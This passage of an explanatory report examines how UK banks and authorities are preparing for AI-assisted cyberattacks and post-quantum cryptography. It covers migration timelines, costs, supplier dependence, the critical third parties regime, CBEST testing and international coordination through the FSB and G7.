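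The Reuters report relied on two unnamed people briefed on the discussion. Several outlets repeated it without independently confirming it. The evidence for the meeting itself is good, because Braddick had told Parliament the day before that it would take place. The reported message also fits what the FPC had said in public. It is unclear how strongly the Bank put the message and whether it named a date in private. The News International describes the Bank as speeding up the earlier timelines, but Business Quarter found no replacement timetable or revised statutory deadline.

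No formal deadline had moved by 5 December, but a large bank can no longer cite the NCSC's dates as proof that it is moving fast enough. "As quickly as possible" is difficult to enforce because a bank and its supervisor may disagree about what is possible. An agreed date for each shared payment system would be more useful to both.

### Are firms ready, and what will it cost?

There is little public evidence on readiness, and most of it comes from outside the UK. Walker reported in November that the ECB had found deficiencies in cyber security and general technology at 92% of the lenders it reviewed. This figure does not measure progress on post-quantum cryptography, but a bank with poor control of its existing technology will probably struggle to compile an inventory of its cryptography.

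*Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's banks scored 2.3 out of 10 in July on a new index of quantum readiness. Their regulator wants them to be fully prepared by 2030, five years before the NCSC's final date. British banks seem to have no comparable public score, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether even the existing timetable is realistic.

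The available cost estimates are rough. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026), Boston Consulting Group expects the upgrade to cost UK banks between $625 million and $1.2 billion, and up to $25 billion worldwide. The article does not explain what these figures include. HSBC made a pre-tax profit of more than $30 billion in 2024, so the industry as a whole can afford even the highest of these figures, though small banks may find their share harder to pay.

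A badly managed migration could cost far more than a careful one. TSB's failed migration in 2018 cost it about £330 million, more than half of Boston Consulting Group's low estimate for the whole UK banking industry. This is a good reason not to rush. It also suggests the estimate may be too low, or assumes everything goes well.

Banks object partly to the timing. *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* (Quinn, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that lenders are preparing to spend large sums earlier than they had expected. Spending the same money two years sooner is not a huge burden in itself, but a bank that hurries may have to replace equipment before the end of its useful life, or buy the first post-quantum products when they are expensive and not well tested.

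Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. CFi.CN reports that HSBC told all its technologists to spend the rest of 2026 strengthening its cyber defences against AI. If that is accurate, one of the world's largest banks has paused its other technology work for about a month. This could help with urgent patches, but a nine-year migration needs people who can work on it throughout. The same specialists are also in demand for new AI systems and tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens on a shared ledger).

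Banks have a stronger case when they object to depending on suppliers. A mid-sized bank cannot make a cloud company or a manufacturer of security modules move faster, yet it remains responsible for the service if the supplier is late. Changing supplier may take years, and the alternative may be no further ahead. The rules are still right to hold the bank responsible, because otherwise nobody would have a duty to its customers. But banks will get more from a supplier if they ask together for the same standard by the same date than if each sends its own questionnaire.

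## What are public authorities doing, and what does the Bank ask of them?

UK authorities can force banks to prepare for cyberattacks, but they have less power over banks' suppliers and none over foreign governments. They have therefore supplemented these powers with a new council, exercises and information sharing. The Bank of England wants authorities in other countries to test AI models more and improve how firms report incidents.

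### Why can't firms solve the problem alone?

Each bank has a reason to wait for the others, because a shared payment system stays exposed until every participant has replaced its digital signatures. If one bank does so in 2028 and the last is not ready until 2032, the first will have paid for the change four years before it can protect the system.

Even if all banks were willing, they would struggle to finish together. Suppose 25 banks share a payment system and each has an independent 95% chance of being ready by an agreed date. All 25 would be ready only about 28% of the time, or 78% if each had a 99% chance. In practice, several banks may be waiting for the same supplier. If one manufacturer's late delivery held up ten of them, only someone who could see all ten orders would know that the manufacturer was the main problem.

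Each bank knows its direct suppliers, but not always the companies those suppliers rely on or which suppliers its rivals use. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service in Virginia left some UK customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland unable to use their accounts normally.

AI may add to this dependence. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide the AI in just over half of the systems that matter most to firms. The figure comes from a survey by the Bank and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), and probably counts only systems that use AI. In the survey's 2024 edition, the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy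 reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk.

### What is the Systemic Resilience Council?

The Systemic Resilience Council is a new group in which the Bank and senior industry figures coordinate their response to risks to the whole financial system. Business Quarter reports that the Bank outlined its plans for the council in the November *Financial Stability Report* and first convened it on 2 December, when it pressed lenders to replace their encryption faster. According to Commerce Security Authority's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which retells a Reuters report, the Bank was addressing the chief executives of banks and market infrastructures.

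Neither account names the council's members or mentions any formal powers. The Bank set up the council itself, so the council can have no more legal authority over firms than the Bank already had. Supervisors can still follow up on council discussions.

Firms and authorities already worked together in the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which plans for disruption and runs exercises. The main difference seems to be seniority. Much of CMORG's work is done by technology and resilience managers, who can design a joint plan but, unlike chief executives, may not be able to commit the money for it.

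The council could agree on when each shared payment system will stop accepting old signatures, but it had announced no dates by 5 December. Many of the smaller banks that use these systems will probably have no seat, since a council that included every chief executive would be too large to decide much. Those banks would need another way to object to a date they could not meet.

### Can regulators compel suppliers to act?

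Regulators normally have to press a supplier through the banks that buy from it. The critical third parties regime is meant to give them direct authority over the few suppliers that matter most. Parliament created it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the advice of the Bank, the PRA and the FCA. A supplier qualifies if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are and how many firms use them. To designate a supplier, the Treasury must notify the supplier of its plan, allow it to respond, and then name it in regulations.

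A designated supplier has to identify what its services depend on, manage its cyber risks, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. Regulators can demand information, order an outside review and direct the supplier to take particular steps. They could probably use that last power to make a cloud company support post-quantum cryptography by a certain date, which no single bank could do.

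Their penalties are less convincing. They can criticise a supplier publicly, restrict its work for financial firms or ban it from that work, but they cannot fine it. Banning a large cloud company would cause much the same disruption that the regime is supposed to prevent, so the company would have good reason to doubt that regulators would do it. The EU's regime has a more practical penalty, which lets authorities charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate.

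The UK has also been slow to use its powers. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and called for it to designate the most important AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. The Treasury had said it expected to decide on the first designations that year. The rules allow up to a year for some of the work, so even a supplier designated soon after the complaint could still have had work to finish when the FPC issued its warning in November.

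The EU had moved faster. In November 2025 its authorities designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They chose the 19 using supplier registers that financial firms had to submit.

Delay is partly justified, because designation imposes real costs and a supplier may challenge a designation that the Treasury has not prepared carefully. The authorities can also point out that banks remain responsible for services they buy from others, so an undesignated supplier is not entirely outside the rules. But this argument is weak for the suppliers the regime was built for, because banks have little influence over them.

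It is less clear whether the Treasury should designate an AI developer. The 53% figure suggests that firms rely on outside AI for important work, but a bank that uses a model to detect fraud could still send payments if the model stopped working. Many firms also buy access to AI models through cloud companies, which the Treasury could designate instead. Above all, the regime covers only the services a developer provides to financial firms, so it would not stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model that criminals could use to attack those firms.

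### How do authorities test the defences?

The Bank's most realistic test is CBEST, which it launched in 2014. The regulators and a firm first agree which of the firm's vital services to target. A specialist company then studies who might attack the firm and how. Next, hired testers imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems, usually for several weeks, and only a few of its staff know about the test. Finally, the firm agrees with its supervisors how to fix the weaknesses the testers found.

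CBEST has no pass mark, but supervisors know the results and can use their ordinary powers if the firm does not make the repairs. STAR-FS uses a similar method, but the firm manages more of the test itself. Both reveal more than a questionnaire could, because a firm may believe its defences work until a tester gets past them.

Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. AI could make such tests cheaper and more frequent. A tester might run a model against a firm's network every month, whereas a full CBEST takes much of a year to plan and complete. But somebody would have to make sure the model did not damage a live payment system.

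Tests of one firm at a time cannot show what would happen if several failed together, so the authorities also run exercises.

| Test or exercise | Who takes part | Live systems? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | One firm and its regulators | Yes | Whether skilled attackers could reach vital services |
| STAR-FS | One firm, which leads the test | Yes | The same, with less work for regulators |
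| CMORG exercise, October 2026 | Firms across the industry | No | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Financial authorities | No | Coordination when several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once |

The authorities test themselves in the December exercise. If attackers stopped payments at two large banks on the same morning and a supplier to a third stopped responding, someone would have to decide which firm the NCSC's experts should help first and whether to tell the public, before anyone is sure, that the three problems are connected. A wrong announcement could cause customers to withdraw their money, while silence could let the attack spread. Neither decision is purely technical, and several authorities would have a say in both.

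Business Quarter's account of the Bank's plans, which include the AI scenario in the 2027 stress test, mentions no exercise in which digital signatures fail. This gap is significant because banks would have to agree quickly on which messages they could still trust, and they have presumably had little practice.

### Do UK banks get early access to restricted AI models?

Some financial firms in the UK have access to advanced models, which they can use to search their own systems for flaws. In July 2026 the Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings these firms together with the financial regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. According to Business Quarter, the members exchange information about new cyber threats and how to use AI for defence.

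Business Quarter does not say which firms belong to the forum, which models they can use or on what terms. The terms matter because a bank that relies on a model for its defences would be exposed if the developer withdrew access at short notice. A contract might also stop a bank from telling others what the model finds.

Suppose six banks have access to a model and one of them finds a serious flaw in a program that 40 banks use. It should tell the program's supplier first. If it also tells the other 39 banks, they can watch for attacks and restrict access to the program until the supplier releases a patch. But an attacker is more likely to find out about the flaw if 40 banks know. A forum can settle in advance who hears about such a flaw and when, which is probably its greatest value to banks without access to the model.

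The UK government gets access through AISI, which tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The authorities can therefore learn what a model can do before criminals have anything comparable. However, AISI does not defend banks. A developer could also decline to take part, and the agreements do little about models from developers that have not signed one.

### What does the Bank ask of authorities abroad?

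The Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. At the end of August 2026 he wrote to finance officials of the G20, the group of large economies to which the FSB reports. SC Media UK's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure* covered his warning. In a lecture in Zurich on 9 November, Bailey called for more testing of AI models and better reporting of incidents.

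More testing would help because nobody has published a test of the newest models against a working bank. If several countries paid for a realistic imitation of a bank and shared the test results, each would learn more than it could alone. They could also test new open-weight models soon after release, which would give banks some warning of what attackers could now do, though it would not prevent misuse.

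Better incident reporting would help authorities notice attacks that cross borders. If the same attackers enter one bank in London, one in Frankfurt and one in Singapore, each local authority may see only a minor incident. In April 2025, the FSB published a common format for incident reports so that authorities can compare them directly. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, and it does not ensure that banks report promptly. Firms under attack often say little at first because they do not know what has happened or fear legal claims.

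The FSB agrees standards and publishes reviews of how far its members have followed them, but it has no power to compel anyone. National authorities have to implement the standards. Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, told a conference in London on 3 December that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in developing the tools that supervisors require, according to the Jerusalem Post.

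One reason, according to Moloney, is that governments treat threats such as quantum decryption as national security matters and may disagree about what to do. This will be hard to change. A central bank can tell its foreign counterparts that a bank is short of capital, but an intelligence agency may not want to tell its own counterparts about a weakness in encryption that it might hope to use itself. Moloney also doubted that higher capital requirements, the usual response to banking risks, were the right tool against cyberattacks. He expected national cyber security centres to play an important part.

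The G7, a smaller group of rich countries, has given more specific advice on cryptography. In January 2026, its Cyber Expert Group, which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, published a roadmap suggesting that financial firms aim to move their most critical systems between 2030 and 2032 and finish by 2035. These dates are close to the NCSC's. The G7 issued another statement on quantum technology in September. Neither document is binding, but similar dates in several countries make it easier for an international bank to plan a single migration rather than a separate one for each country.

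Progress elsewhere looks uneven. On 3 December the Swiss regulator FINMA told financial institutions to plan their migration in advance, citing its survey, which found that action plans and concrete strategies were missing.

The UK will have more influence than usual over this work in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency while Bailey still chairs the FSB. HM Treasury told him in October that international collaboration would be "vital" to addressing the risks from new technology. The UK can use the two positions to put cyber risk high on the agenda, but other governments can still decline to share what they know.

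### Are these arrangements strong enough?

The lack of deadlines is a weakness. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, reports that in July the European Central Bank gave banks until 31 October to fix weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers could exploit. The order covered the European businesses of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. By contrast, the UK authorities are still consulting on their cyber risk guidance and will accept comments until 26 February 2027.

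The authorities answer that the guidance only clarifies rules that already apply, so banks have no excuse to wait for it. That is legally correct, but a bank choosing between several urgent projects will usually start with the one that has a deadline. The UK could reasonably set deadlines for work that a bank controls, such as removing unsupported software from its public website. A deadline for replacing shared cryptography is harder to enforce fairly, because a well-run bank could miss it when a supplier is late.

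*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that others have asked authorities for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies. The call for action on patching is sound, since one supplier's slow patch can expose every bank that uses its product. UK regulators could act through the critical third parties regime, but only against suppliers that the Treasury has designated. Quick answers make sense for tasks such as listing the people to call when several banks fail at once, but they would be dangerous for changes to live payment systems.

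The number of groups is another concern. A large bank may now send people to the Systemic Resilience Council, CMORG and the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, while also answering to the PRA and the FCA and following the NCSC's advice. Many of the same specialists will have to prepare for all of them. The Bank justified the council by citing a need for greater coordination, and the work would be sensibly divided if chief executives set priorities, CMORG planned and rehearsed, and the forum dealt with AI. It would be a bad sign if all three asked firms for separate progress reports on the same migration.

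The hardest criticism to answer is that the UK depends on foreign companies and agencies. American companies supply most of the leading AI models and cloud services that British banks use, and the NSA was the first to warn publicly about the undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography. The Prime Minister's spokesperson replied that the NSA's advice was consistent with warnings the NCSC had given for some time. This shows that the two agencies agree on what organisations should do, but it does not establish that British officials have seen the details of the weaknesses. Without those details, they would have to take the American assessment of the danger largely on trust.

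The UK cannot realistically build its own version of everything its banks use. Wraight reports that techUK, a technology industry body, thinks sovereignty depends on control and choice. On this view, a bank that could move its fraud checks from one American model to another within a month would be safer than one tied to a single British supplier. The argument suits techUK's members, many of which sell foreign technology, but it is reasonable for AI models, which firms can often replace. It is less persuasive for cloud services, because moving a bank's main systems to another provider can take years.
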